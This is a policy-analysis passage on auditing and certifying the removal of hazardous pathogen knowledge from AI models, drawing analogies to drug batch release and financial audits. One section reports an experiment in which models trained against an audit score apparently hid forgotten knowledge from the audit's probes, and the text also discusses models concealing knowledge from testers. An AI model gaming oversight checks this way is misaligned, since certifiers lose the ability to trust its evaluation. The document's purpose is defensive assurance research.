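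It's unclear how far any of this carries over to pathogens. Ataee and Triantafillou regard the fictitious-author benchmark as closer to deleting particular training records than to removing a concept, which may require broader changes to the model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that unlearning removed knowledge from the original training more slowly than knowledge added later. The invented authors were added later, whereas a model learns most of its virology in its original training. If that pattern holds for language models, unlearning would leave more hazardous knowledge behind than these figures suggest, but the audit did not measure this.

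### Statistical audits of unlearning

Privacy researchers have developed tests with a known rate of false alarms. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, start from the quantity ε introduced earlier, which limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. A larger ε means a weaker guarantee. Their auditor plays a guessing game:

1. She divides some records into batches and picks half of the batches at random for training.
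2. She trains a model on those batches and the rest of the data, then runs the unlearning algorithm to remove the chosen batches.
3. Looking only at the unlearned model, she guesses which batches it once contained, and may abstain where she is unsure.
4. She repeats the game many times. If she guesses better than a given ε would allow, the true ε must be larger.

The result is a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence, so the auditor can reject a developer's claim of a smaller ε.

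The audit's most useful finding concerned a method whose mathematical guarantee holds only for models whose training error has a simple bowl-like (convex) shape. Neural networks don't meet that condition. On an image classifier, the audit found that ε was at least 142.5, which is too large for the guarantee to be of practical use. An auditor who only confirmed that the developer had run the algorithm as published would have missed this.

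A low bound is much less informative. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested a method whose guarantee does hold for neural networks, and weakened the guarantee step by step until ε reached 100,000. At that level the guarantee permits practically any difference, yet the audit still returned a bound of about zero. The method may remove far more than its guarantee requires, or the auditor may be bad at this guessing game. The bounds came closer to the stated ε on simpler, convex problems, which suggests that the audit can work well but doesn't show which explanation is right for neural networks.

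This audit also tests an algorithm rather than the model on sale. The auditor has to repeat training and unlearning, sometimes more than a hundred times. The team did this with a small image classifier and a small model trained on Shakespeare's text, but nobody could retrain a large language model that often to certify it.

Google's framework uses samples of a model's output. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes the usual approach, a two-sample test. The auditor collects outputs from the unlearned model and a retrained reference model, then tests whether the two sets plausibly come from the same distribution. If they don't, the auditor concludes that unlearning failed.

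That conclusion can be wrong. Two models trained on the same clean data can produce different distributions because their training runs used different batch sizes. In Google's experiments, models retrained entirely without the unwanted data failed the two-sample test. The proposed remedy is a three-sample test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained reference or to the original. The retrained models passed this test. Of the four approximate unlearning methods, only the one that trains the model on random labels passed. Ribero notes that the team used simplified versions of the methods, so these results do not rank them.

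The three-sample test sets a lenient standard for hazardous knowledge, because a model can be closer to the clean reference than to the original and still retain a good deal of the original's knowledge. The test also requires both of those models, and a developer that filtered its data from the start may never have trained an unfiltered original.

In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, the technical paper behind the framework, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) prove that their two-sample tests keep false alarms at the chosen rate for any number of samples. The guarantee against misses is weaker, because for a given number of samples it covers only differences above a certain size. Even under the most favourable assumption in the proof, that size shrinks with the sixth root of the number of samples, so an auditor who wants the guarantee to cover differences half as large needs about 64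 times as many samples.

These audits can therefore refute a claim of removal but can't prove one. If the auditor finds a difference that chance would rarely produce, she has evidence against the developer's claim. If she finds none, there may be no difference, or it may be too small for her sample or of a kind her test doesn't detect. Goel and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it estimates a lower bound on residual information. They argue that a high estimate is enough to fail a model, but concede that they can't offer certified guarantees. Proving removal would require an upper bound on what anyone could extract by any means.

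### What a pass means

An outcome check's sensitivity is the probability that it fails a model that holds residual knowledge. It is below 1, and for hazardous knowledge it is usually unknown. To estimate it, a certifier would need to run the check on a set of models known to hide the knowledge and count how many failed. The estimate would apply only to models that hide knowledge in similar ways. For example, a multiple-choice test might catch nearly every untreated model but hardly any that had learned to pick wrong options. Any calculation of how many models to check depends on the check's sensitivity.

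Sensitivity can also fall once developers know the test. Song and colleagues demonstrated this by adding their own audit score to the training objective, so that a model earned a penalty for internal access to the forgotten names. They tried three penalty strengths, with three training runs at each:

| Strength of penalty | Audit score | Share of removed answers recovered after retraining |
|---|---|---|
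| 0 | 0.67 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.387 |

The audit score improved, but the removed knowledge became easier to restore. A separate measure of how deeply the knowledge had been removed, which transplants internal activity between models, hardly changed. The models had apparently learned to keep the names out of the places the audit checked. This is one small experiment on fictitious authors, and a different penalty might have worked better, but it is a clear warning against publishing an internal measurement and then certifying whoever scores well on it.

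Relearning tests may hold up better, because they measure something close to what the regulator cares about. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes the delay before a model relearns as a measure of unlearning and, as its title indicates, also as something to maximise. Training a model this way might make the removed knowledge harder to restore in general, or it might protect only against the kind of retraining the developer practised on. A certifier who used the developer's retraining method would get the same reassuring result in both cases, so she would need to vary the training material and settings, and keep them from the developer until the model was final.

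This problem can arise even when a developer doesn't intend to cheat. A team that makes fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a public test has also fitted its model to that test, though less directly. The certifier sees only the version that passed and can't learn about the other forty-nine from its score.

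## The case for requiring both kinds of evidence

If the certifier could also read the developer's records, she would know about the other forty-nine versions and could discount the winning score. Testing, in turn, can reveal information the model has inferred, which an audit can miss.

The argument for requiring both process audits and spot-checks is that they often fail for different reasons. A filter may miss a paper because its author used an unusual name for a virus. A set of questions may miss the knowledge because the model has learned to refuse to answer them. If neither mistake makes the other more likely, a model that holds the knowledge gets a certificate only when two unrelated mistakes occur.

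*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* makes a similar case, describing process and outcomes as "complementary but incomplete signals" of a system's quality. In its framework, assessors interview the people who build and run a system and examine the data, the model and the experimental results. The research team tested this on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They didn't try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across many fields. For now, the case for combining evidence about process and outcomes rests mostly on probability.

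### How much a pass lowers the risk

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a test fails 70% of models that hold residual knowledge (a sensitivity of 70%) and passes 95% of clean models. Suppose also that an audited pipeline leaves residual knowledge in 10% of the models it produces.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 hold residual knowledge, and 30 of them pass the test. The other 900 are clean, and 855 of them pass. Of the 885 models that pass, 30 still hold the knowledge, so a model that passes has about a 3.4% chance of holding it.

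Now suppose the regulator knows nothing about the pipeline and starts from a 50% risk that a model has residual knowledge. Out of 1,000 models, 150 with residual knowledge pass, along with 475 clean ones. A model that passes therefore still has a 24% risk of residual knowledge.

| Evidence the regulator has | Chance that the model holds residual knowledge |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A sound process audit | 10% |
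| A passed test | 24% |
| Both | 3.4% |

In general, let r be the risk before the test, s the test's sensitivity and c the share of clean models that pass. Bayes' rule gives

risk after a pass = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c]

With these figures, a pass cuts the odds that the model holds the knowledge by about two-thirds, whatever the starting point. A regulator with no process evidence would need a test with about 97% sensitivity to lower the probability from 50% to 3.4%.

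The starting figures are hard to obtain. An auditor has to estimate the 10% by testing earlier models made with the same pipeline, because documents alone can't establish it, and the 50% is only a way of expressing ignorance. The records may also be false. If there is one chance in ten that they are, and false records leave the regulator back at 50%, the starting risk is 14% and a pass lowers it to 4.9%. In this example, combining the two sources is still better than using either alone.

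### When both checks miss the same thing

The calculation assumes that the test catches models that slip through this pipeline as reliably as it catches others. That assumption fails if the developer's filter and the certifier's test use the same list of topics. If the list omits one virus, for example, the filter lets papers on that virus into the training data, and the tester never asks about it. The test might still catch 70% of untreated models, but it would catch far fewer of those that went through this filter.

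| Sensitivity to models that slip through the pipeline | Risk after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row, a model with residual knowledge passes exactly as often as a clean one, so a pass is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. Only the other of the regulator's two favourable reports counts as evidence.

The same thing can happen without a shared list if the developer writes both the filter and the test. Even honest engineers will leave a technique out of both if they don't realise it is dangerous. Commercial pressure can also bias both at once. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the most capable AI companies, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96%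 of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

A test also loses value once the developer has used it in training, as happened when Song and colleagues trained models to do well on their own audit score. An auditor could confirm that the developer followed its pipeline, and a tester could record a good score, without either noticing that the pipeline had used the test in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent, but reports that they often decline to do so. It also suggests planting canary data in the material so that the auditor can later detect whether a model was trained on it.

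Even two checks with unrelated weaknesses offer less protection against someone who looks for the gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this lesson from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own systems. Each layer of defence can stop most attacks, but a determined attacker may still find a way through the gaps in all of them. The calculation above gives only the chance that a model holds the knowledge, so the certifier would have to use relearning tests to estimate the chance that a skilled user could restore it.

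### Where other industries check both

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how several other industries assess safety. In the dairy trade, farmers and cooperatives test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain. According to the appendix, this arrangement is strong because the testers work separately, with different methods and incentives, so one may catch contamination that another missed.

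European product law links the paperwork to the tests more directly. A manufacturer may declare its own product safe, but it must base the declaration on tests against agreed standards, keep detailed technical documents and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body also reviews the design and runs tests. Authorities then spot-check products on the market and can order recalls. A similar rule for the pathogen model would let the developer declare that its filter worked, while the regulator kept the right to test any released version.

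Aviation regulators approve new design elements in advance and also require simulations and flight tests. The appendix similarly concludes from safety engineering more broadly that an audit of the company's practices must accompany analysis of a technical system. It doesn't measure how many accidents the second kind of check prevented, and it warns against copying these industries in every respect. Food safety also rests on a century of research into what makes food dangerous, while certifiers of knowledge removal have no comparable research to draw on.

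### Four levels of assurance

How much evidence a certifier can combine depends on what the developer lets her see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The paper's dates and costs are its own estimates from January 2026, and it calls the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
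| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, with blocking software on or off; the company's own statements about training | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; parts of the training data; interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, given some investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models' weights and internal activity; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
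| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor of the pathogen model would ask it her own questions but take the developer's word for the filtering. AAL-2 would let her combine both kinds of evidence. She could search part of the training data for papers the filter should have caught, repeat some of the developer's tests, and check that the model she examined is the one on sale. She would still have to assume that the samples were representative and that the company wasn't actively deceiving her.

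At AAL-3 she would no longer depend on samples, and most concealment should come to light. But the proposed evidence for this level includes cryptographic proof of training, which Liang and colleagues consider computationally prohibitive for large language models. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 where the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a well-funded company that is trying to cheat, and could be used to verify agreements between states. The paper called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

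These levels cover a company's safety and security in general, so a certifier of knowledge removal would have to adapt them. For example, relearning tests require the ability to retrain the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this ability separately from its grades of access to the model's workings, so the certifier would need to request it specifically.

The paper also proposes that findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. Each certificate would state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, and what would count as a material change. If one of these conditions changed, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it. This is sensible because the 10% in the calculation applies to the pipeline the auditor examined, and the pass applies to the version the tester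 examined. If the developer later adds new training data, neither necessarily describes the updated model. The paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new assessment, which is a question for the rules on revalidation.

### What current law looks at

Most of the new American law on AI audits concerns procedures. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's safety requirements, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings.

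The act requires these developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities and to summarise the results when they release a model. An auditor could therefore find that a developer skipped a biological test it had promised to run, but the audit rule does not require her to test the model herself.

The act also fits knowledge removal poorly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons but excludes information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from another source. A filter removes published papers, so a model that only repeated one of them might create no risk under the act, even though the filter had failed. The act applies more easily to a false claim of removal, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

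Illinois is unusual in requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that neither California nor New York does. California has since passed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Yet it defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

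That definition is narrower than some descriptions of the law. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version would have created standards for assessing AI systems and models, including an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, still refers to independent assessments of systems and models. The designated organisations may well test models, but the final act doesn't include model tests in a covered audit.

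The other California law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Rules like these reduce one shared cause of error, an auditor who has reasons to agree with the developer.

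European law comes closer to covering both kinds of evidence. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand technical access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either to check compliance when documents have not settled the matter or to investigate systemic risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). Neither measure requires a matched audit and test before a developer can claim that a model lacks some knowledge.

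The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*), so it too is mainly about procedures. None of these measures appears to provide for certifying knowledge removal.

### Cost and unearned confidence

One objection is that requiring both kinds of evidence could double the cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that AAL-2 costs perhaps two or three times as much as AAL-1, which is consistent with that. Gomez and colleagues, writing about companies' internal audit teams, rate costs only as low, medium or high. They consider audits of models the most expensive kind, because they need scarce specialists and repeated testing, and the quickest to go out of date. They consider audits of governance cheaper and longer-lasting.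 Combining them costs the most in total, in their judgement, though they expect some savings from joint planning and shared evidence.

If the auditor and the tester both work from the developer's topic list, they avoid compiling a second one, but they are more likely to miss the same virus. A certifier could more safely save on computing, since rerunning a filter takes far less of it than training a reference model.

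Whether the extra test is worth running also depends on how reliable the pipeline already is. If the pipeline leaves residual knowledge in 10% of models, passing the invented test from earlier lowers the risk by almost seven percentage points. If the pipeline fails only 1% of the time, a pass lowers the risk to about 0.3%. A regulator might reasonably skip the test at that point for a minor hazard, though probably not for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

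The more serious worry is that a weak test will make people too confident. A certificate that reports a sound process and a passed test looks the same whether the test's sensitivity is 70% or 20%. Financial auditors call a version of this problem the expectations gap. The public tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor offers only reasonable assurance. Developers may become overconfident too. Suppose the team is less careful with the filter because it trusts the test to catch mistakes, and the share of models with residual knowledge rises from 10% to 25%. A model that passes the test then has a 9.5% risk of residual knowledge, almost as high as the 10% risk from the careful pipeline with no test.

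California's SB 813 contains one modest safeguard against giving audits too much weight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A regulator could go further and require each certificate to state the test's measured sensitivity and the kinds of models it was measured on. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the cautious course is to give a pass no credit and keep the process audit's estimate of the risk. The test would still be worth running, because a failure could reveal something the auditor had missed.

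## The drug-manufacturing template: validate the process and test every batch

For decades, makers of injectable drugs have used a sterility test that misses many faulty batches. Laboratories have to open a vial to test it, so they test only a few from each batch, and patients receive untested vials. Drug regulators therefore also require evidence about the manufacturing process.

Accidents with infusion fluids led regulators to require process validation. In 1970 and 1971, contaminated fluids from one American manufacturer caused bloodstream infections in hospitals across the United States. In 1972, several patients died in Devonport, England, after receiving dextrose from a batch in which the steriliser had failed to heat some of the bottles properly. By most accounts, that batch had passed its sterility test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required validation of sterilisation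 in its 1978 manufacturing rules and published a general guideline on process validation in 1987.

Process validation is documented evidence that a process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which replaced the 1987 guideline, starts from the principle that testing alone can't adequately assure quality, so the manufacturer has to build quality in and control every step. The guidance isn't binding, but federal drug law treats a drug as adulterated if the methods used to make it fall short of good manufacturing practice. The FDA can therefore object to a batch without finding anything wrong with its contents.

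### Design, qualification and continued verification

Suppose a company wants to sell an injectable drug in glass vials, which it will fill in batches of 10,000 and then sterilise with steam. The FDA divides the validation of such a process into three stages.

In the design stage, the company's engineers find out which variables matter. They might make small trial batches, vary the temperature, the length of the heating cycle and the way the vials are stacked, and record why they chose each limit. In the terms used in European rules, sterility is a critical quality attribute, meaning an important property of the product, and steam temperature is a critical process parameter, meaning a setting that affects such a property. The FDA wants especially close control of the process where a manufacturer can't readily measure a property in the product, and gives microbial contamination as an example.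 Residual knowledge in an AI model would also fit this description.

In the qualification stage, the company shows that its equipment works across the whole operating range it will need, including stops and restarts. It then makes commercial batches with the staff, materials and procedures of ordinary production, and samples them more heavily than usual. A written protocol sets out the tests, the number of samples and the expected results in advance. Staff may exclude a result only for a documented scientific reason, and they must state clearly in the final report whether the process is under control. In most cases the company must finish this stage before it starts selling the drug, but it may then sell the qualification batches if they are acceptable.

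The FDA leaves the number of batches to the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) also asks manufacturers to justify their number, but generally accepts three consecutive batches as a minimum. Three successful batches are thin evidence because, as Yang points out in *Process Validation*, they don't show how likely future batches are to pass. A process that spoils one batch in five would still produce three good ones in a row about half the time.

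Continued verification makes up for some of this weakness. The company collects data from later batches, and the FDA recommends that a statistician or someone with similar training design the analysis. The company continues heavier sampling until it has enough results to estimate how much the batches vary. Complaints and production-line reports also count as evidence, and after a significant change the company may have to return to the earlier stages.

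This work costs money, so manufacturers have to decide where to concentrate it. *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), guidance from PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, took effect in October. It advises manufacturers to use risk assessments to find the areas most likely to affect product quality and patients' health. The equivalent for a developer would be to spend more effort on a filter's handling of pandemic pathogens than of minor ones.

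### One batch, from the ingredients to the signature

Once the process is validated, the company still has to decide whether each batch may be sold. This decision, called batch release, draws on both records and tests. The American rules, which the government keeps up to date online in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), take the batch of vials through these steps:

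1. The company keeps each delivery of ingredients out of production until its quality control unit has approved it. It may rely on the supplier's analysis only if it runs at least one identity test itself and periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable.
2. Staff work from a copy of the master record, which holds the complete instructions for the product. One person adds each ingredient and a second person verifies it. The batch record shows the equipment, the ingredient lots, and who performed and checked each significant step.
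3. During production, staff test samples against interim limits, as section 211.110 requires. Where possible, the company derives these limits from the average and the variability of earlier acceptable batches.
4. After sterilisation, a laboratory tests the finished vials. Section 211.165 requires every batch to meet its final specification before release, including the identity and strength of the active ingredient, and another section requires a sterility test for any product sold as sterile.
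5. The quality control unit reviews all the records and approves or rejects the batch. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company has to investigate.

The company also keeps a reserve sample from the batch, usually until a year after the expiry date, so that it can repeat most of the tests if someone later questions the product. Section 211.165 also requires it to establish the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility of its test methods, which is roughly what the previous section suggested for certificates of knowledge removal.

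The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch before it leaves quarantine. This person must ensure, among other things, that the records are complete, the process remains in its validated state, the test results meet the specification, and any investigations have gone far enough. She may delegate this work and rely on the company's quality system, but she needs continuing assurance that her reliance is justified.

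The short certificate she signs identifies the product, the batch and the destination country, and states that "all the manufacturing stages" complied with good manufacturing practice and the product's marketing authorisation. It does not explicitly state that the vials are sterile. Test results count towards compliance because the authorisation requires them. The certificate chiefly asserts that the manufacturer followed the pipeline, in the terms used earlier for the pathogen model, and the reader relies on validation to show that the pipeline works.

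The Qualified Person works for the manufacturer or importer, so their signature is not an outside check. Two other European rules come closer. Some blood and immunological products may also need release by an official control authority, and a laboratory inside the European Union normally has to test each batch of an imported drug, unless the exporting country has an agreement with the EU. A certifier who doubted a developer's own test results would benefit more from rules like these than from another signature by the developer's staff.

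### Why twenty vials can't establish sterility

Suppose a fault in the steriliser leaves 1% of the vials contaminated, or 100 out of 10,000. The laboratory tests 20 vials, a usual number for a batch of this size. Each vial it picks has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The chance of finding at least one contaminated vial is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

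More than four times out of five, the faulty batch would pass. The same formula gives the results for other levels of contamination, here assuming a very large batch:

| Share of vials contaminated | Chance that a test of 20 finds one | Vials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the laboratory detects contamination in every contaminated vial it opens. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) notes that the test's nutrient medium may support the growth of only some microbes, and concludes that the test can reveal only major failures. If the test detected contamination in half of the contaminated vials, the 18% would fall to about 10%.

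Manufacturers who sterilise with steam usually aim for no more than one chance in a million that a vial contains a live microbe. To confirm this by testing, with 95% confidence, they would have to open about three million vials and find them all clean. They can support the claim from process data instead, because heat kills microbes at a regular rate. If N₀ is the number of microbes at the start and D is the time needed to kill 90% of them, the expected number left after time t is

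N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

With 100 microbes in a vial and a D of one minute, eight minutes of heating leaves an expected 0.000001 survivors. Engineers can measure D by heating hardy spores for short periods, which leave enough survivors to count, and then calculate the effect of longer heating. The calculation holds only if every vial gets the heat, so they must also measure the temperature at the coldest places in the load. The manufacturer could have recognized the danger in Devonport without testing every bottle if it had known, and acted on, the temperature of the bottles that stayed too cool.

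### Parametric release

Process data are better evidence of sterility than the sterility test, so European regulators let some manufacturers skip the test. In this practice, called parametric release, the manufacturer releases a batch based on its sterilisation data. It is one form of real-time release testing, in which measurements taken during production replace tests of the finished product. The *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025) allows such testing for chemical and biological products, and a company may be able to eliminate some or all finished-product tests. The officials who assess the company's application have to work with those who inspect its factory.

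In *Annex 17*, the European Commission sets demanding conditions for parametric release:

- The company sterilises the product in its final container, with moist heat, dry heat or radiation.
- It has a history of complying with good manufacturing practice and can show that it controls and understands the process.
- It measures the microbes on every batch before sterilisation, taking its samples from worst-case positions, and identifies what it finds in case the organisms form resistant spores.
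- Two independent systems check the sterilisation record. They may be two people, or one person and a validated computer system.
- The regulator has approved the arrangement.

After approval, the manufacturer can't use the sterility test to release a batch when the process data look bad. If the steriliser ran too cool, the batch fails even if all 20 sampled vials are clean, because that result is weak statistical evidence that the rest are sterile.

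When a company has controlled a property only indirectly, the European Commission tells it to enter the result on the batch's certificate of analysis as "Complies if tested", with a footnote naming real-time release as the method. Readers can then tell which properties were tested and which the manufacturer inferred. A certificate for an AI model could mark subjects the same way if the filter covers them but nobody has tested them.

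### Translating the regime to knowledge removal

Most of the regime has a plausible counterpart for the pathogen model. The correspondences in this table are only a proposal.

| Drug manufacture | Knowledge removal |
|---|---|
| Specification | A definition of the forbidden subject, with pass marks for the outcome checks |
| Critical process parameters | The filter's recall and threshold, and the permitted data sources |
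| Interim limits | The expected share of documents dropped at each stage |
| Qualification runs | Several complete training runs with unusually heavy testing |
| Batch | One trained model |
| Batch record | Data manifests, filter settings, training logs and checkpoint history |
| Reserve sample | A stored copy of the weights that were tested |
| Release signature | A named person's certificate for one version of the model |

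A specification for the pathogen model might require it to score no better than a reference model on questions kept from the developer, both before and after a stated amount of retraining. Drug makers run stability tests to learn how long their product keeps and under what conditions, then print an expiry date and storage instructions on it. A developer could similarly state how much retraining the model had withstood, and with what material.

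Recall, the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches, is the parameter that matters most, but the developer can't measure it with an instrument, as it can temperature, because someone has to know which documents are unwanted. An auditor could choose 299 known virology papers at random from the relevant literature and add them to the filter's input without telling the developer which ones they are. If the filter caught them all, she could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of papers like those. The result wouldn't apply to kinds of paper that her collection left out.

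The classifier's threshold is simpler because it is a number in a settings file. A higher threshold for flagging a document keeps more harmless biology but also more hazardous papers, so the qualification runs should cover any value the developer means to use. Each data source needs its own approval, as each drug ingredient does. If the developer buys a collection that a supplier has already filtered, the rule for suppliers' analyses applies directly, and the developer should test at least part of each delivery and periodically check the supplier's results.

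Drug makers also face the risk of one product contaminating another. Penicillin can cause dangerous allergic reactions, so American rules require separate facilities for it and forbid the sale of any other drug in which the prescribed test detects it. A developer that keeps hazardous biology texts for research, as O'Brien and colleagues did to test their filtered models, could similarly store the texts where the main training software can't access them.

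Interim limits could save money as well as improve safety. If several earlier runs on similar data dropped between 8% and 9% of documents, a new run that dropped 3% should stop for investigation before the expensive training begins. The filter may have failed to load its full list of terms, or the new data may contain less biology, and either explanation would be cheap to check at that point.

The rule that a good test result can't make up for a bad process also applies to models. If records show that a team added an unfiltered biology collection late in training, a low score on WMDP-Bio shouldn't be enough for the developer to keep its certificate. The score might be accurate, but a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that the model didn't learn hazardous knowledge from that collection.

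Parametric release is harder to justify for models. It would mean certifying the pathogen model from its filter records without testing it. That requires process measurements that accurately predict the property being certified. Steam temperature and heating time predict sterility because the death rate of microbes is known, but no comparable formula relates a filter's recall to what the model learns. If 10,000 papers cover a subject and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain. A small model might learn almost nothing from those, while a large one might learn a good deal, especially if a few of them are reviews that summarise the rest.

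The requirement to sterilise in the final container also fits knowledge removal poorly. Filtering resembles aseptic manufacture, in which a company keeps microbes out at every step and doesn't sterilise the filled product. *Annex 17* does not allow parametric release for products made that way, so by analogy filtering would not qualify. Unlearning is closer to sterilisation at the end, since it acts on the trained model, but it has proved less dependable than filtering and lacks a measured, reliable effect.

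### Where the comparison breaks down

A sample of vials represents the rest of the batch because the same equipment made them all under the same conditions. A model, by contrast, is one item that the developer copies many times, so a certifier needs to test only one copy and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the others match. But if the tested copy has a defect, so does every other copy. The certifier also can't learn how much the pipeline's results vary between training runs by examining more copies.

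She has to sample questions. Suppose 1% of the ways of asking about a pathogen would draw out the hidden knowledge. If she tries 20 of them at random, she has an 18% chance of discovering it, the same as the laboratory had with its vials. A user who tries 1,000 is almost certain to succeed, whereas a patient receives one vial and has a 1% chance of being harmed by the contaminated batch.

In practice, users and developers don't pick questions at random. Engineers can treat microbes' survival as a matter of chance because microbes don't deliberately evade sterilisation. But people who want the pathogen model's knowledge will share the prompts that work and retrain the weights if they have them. A developer may also train its model to pass the certifier's test. Drug makers can't train microbes to evade a test, though they can still cheat by falsifying records or retesting until a sample passes.

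Sterility also has an agreed test. Pharmacopoeias, the official books of drug standards, specify how many containers to sample, which media to use and how long to wait. A laboratory can add known microbes to its medium to check that they grow. Testers of AI models could do something similar by building models that deliberately conceal knowledge and seeing whether their checks expose it. But they haven't agreed on which checks to use, or even on what counts as a trace of the knowledge. The sterility test is weak, but drug regulators know its weaknesses well, so they can decide how much process evidence to demand alongside it.

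The most practical difficulty is the cost of qualification. A drug maker can afford three validation batches because it will go on to sell hundreds of similar ones. A developer may use a pipeline for only one large model before changing it, so three full training runs would roughly triple the computing cost of training that model. *Annex 15* would not let the developer simply train smaller models instead, because the European Commission normally expects validation batches to be as large as commercial ones.

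Drug regulators allow bracketing, in which a manufacturer with extensive knowledge of its process validates the extremes of a range, such as the weakest and strongest doses, and infers that the process works in between. A developer could likewise validate its filter on a small model and a large one to certify the sizes between them. This would help with a family of models, but the developer would still have to validate the filter on the largest, which is the most expensive to train and the most likely to work out missing knowledge for itself.

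Small-scale studies can also support a qualification. A developer could try its filter at tolerable expense on models of 6.9 billion parameters, the size O'Brien and colleagues used. The FDA warns that manufacturers must understand how closely a small-scale version of a process represents the commercial one, and it wants data from commercial-scale batches before sales begin. For knowledge removal, someone would first have to show that results at 6.9 billion parameters predict results at the size being sold. Testing filtered models of increasing size in the same way would at least reveal a trend.

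The closest fit is concurrent release, which lets a manufacturer sell a batch before completing the qualification study. The FDA expects this to be rare, and mentions drugs with little demand, radioactive drugs that decay quickly, and drugs in short supply. A large AI model resembles a drug with little demand, since its developer runs the process only occasionally. Each drug batch must still pass all its release criteria, and the manufacturer must monitor it closely after sale and act on any bad results from the rest of the study.

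That arrangement could suit a developer that keeps the pathogen model on its own servers. The developer could release the model based on small-scale studies and heavy testing, label the pipeline's validation as incomplete, and withdraw access if later runs revealed a fault. Drug makers must be able to trace every lot in case of a recall. A developer that publishes its weights can't recall them, so it has to gather the qualification evidence before release.

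## The financial-audit template: less direct testing where controls are trusted

Drug regulators let a manufacturer skip the sterility test only in narrow cases, but financial auditors routinely test a company's figures less when they find that its own controls work, a decision called control reliance. Their professional standards express this trade-off as a formula and also set a minimum amount of direct testing.

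### The audit risk model

Suppose a furniture wholesaler reports that its customers owe it $1 million at the end of the year. That figure would be too high if staff had recorded January sales in December, or billed customers for furniture that never left the warehouse. To prevent this, the billing software won't issue an invoice until the warehouse has scanned a shipping note, and a supervisor reviews any exceptions. The auditor writes to a sample of customers and asks what they owe.

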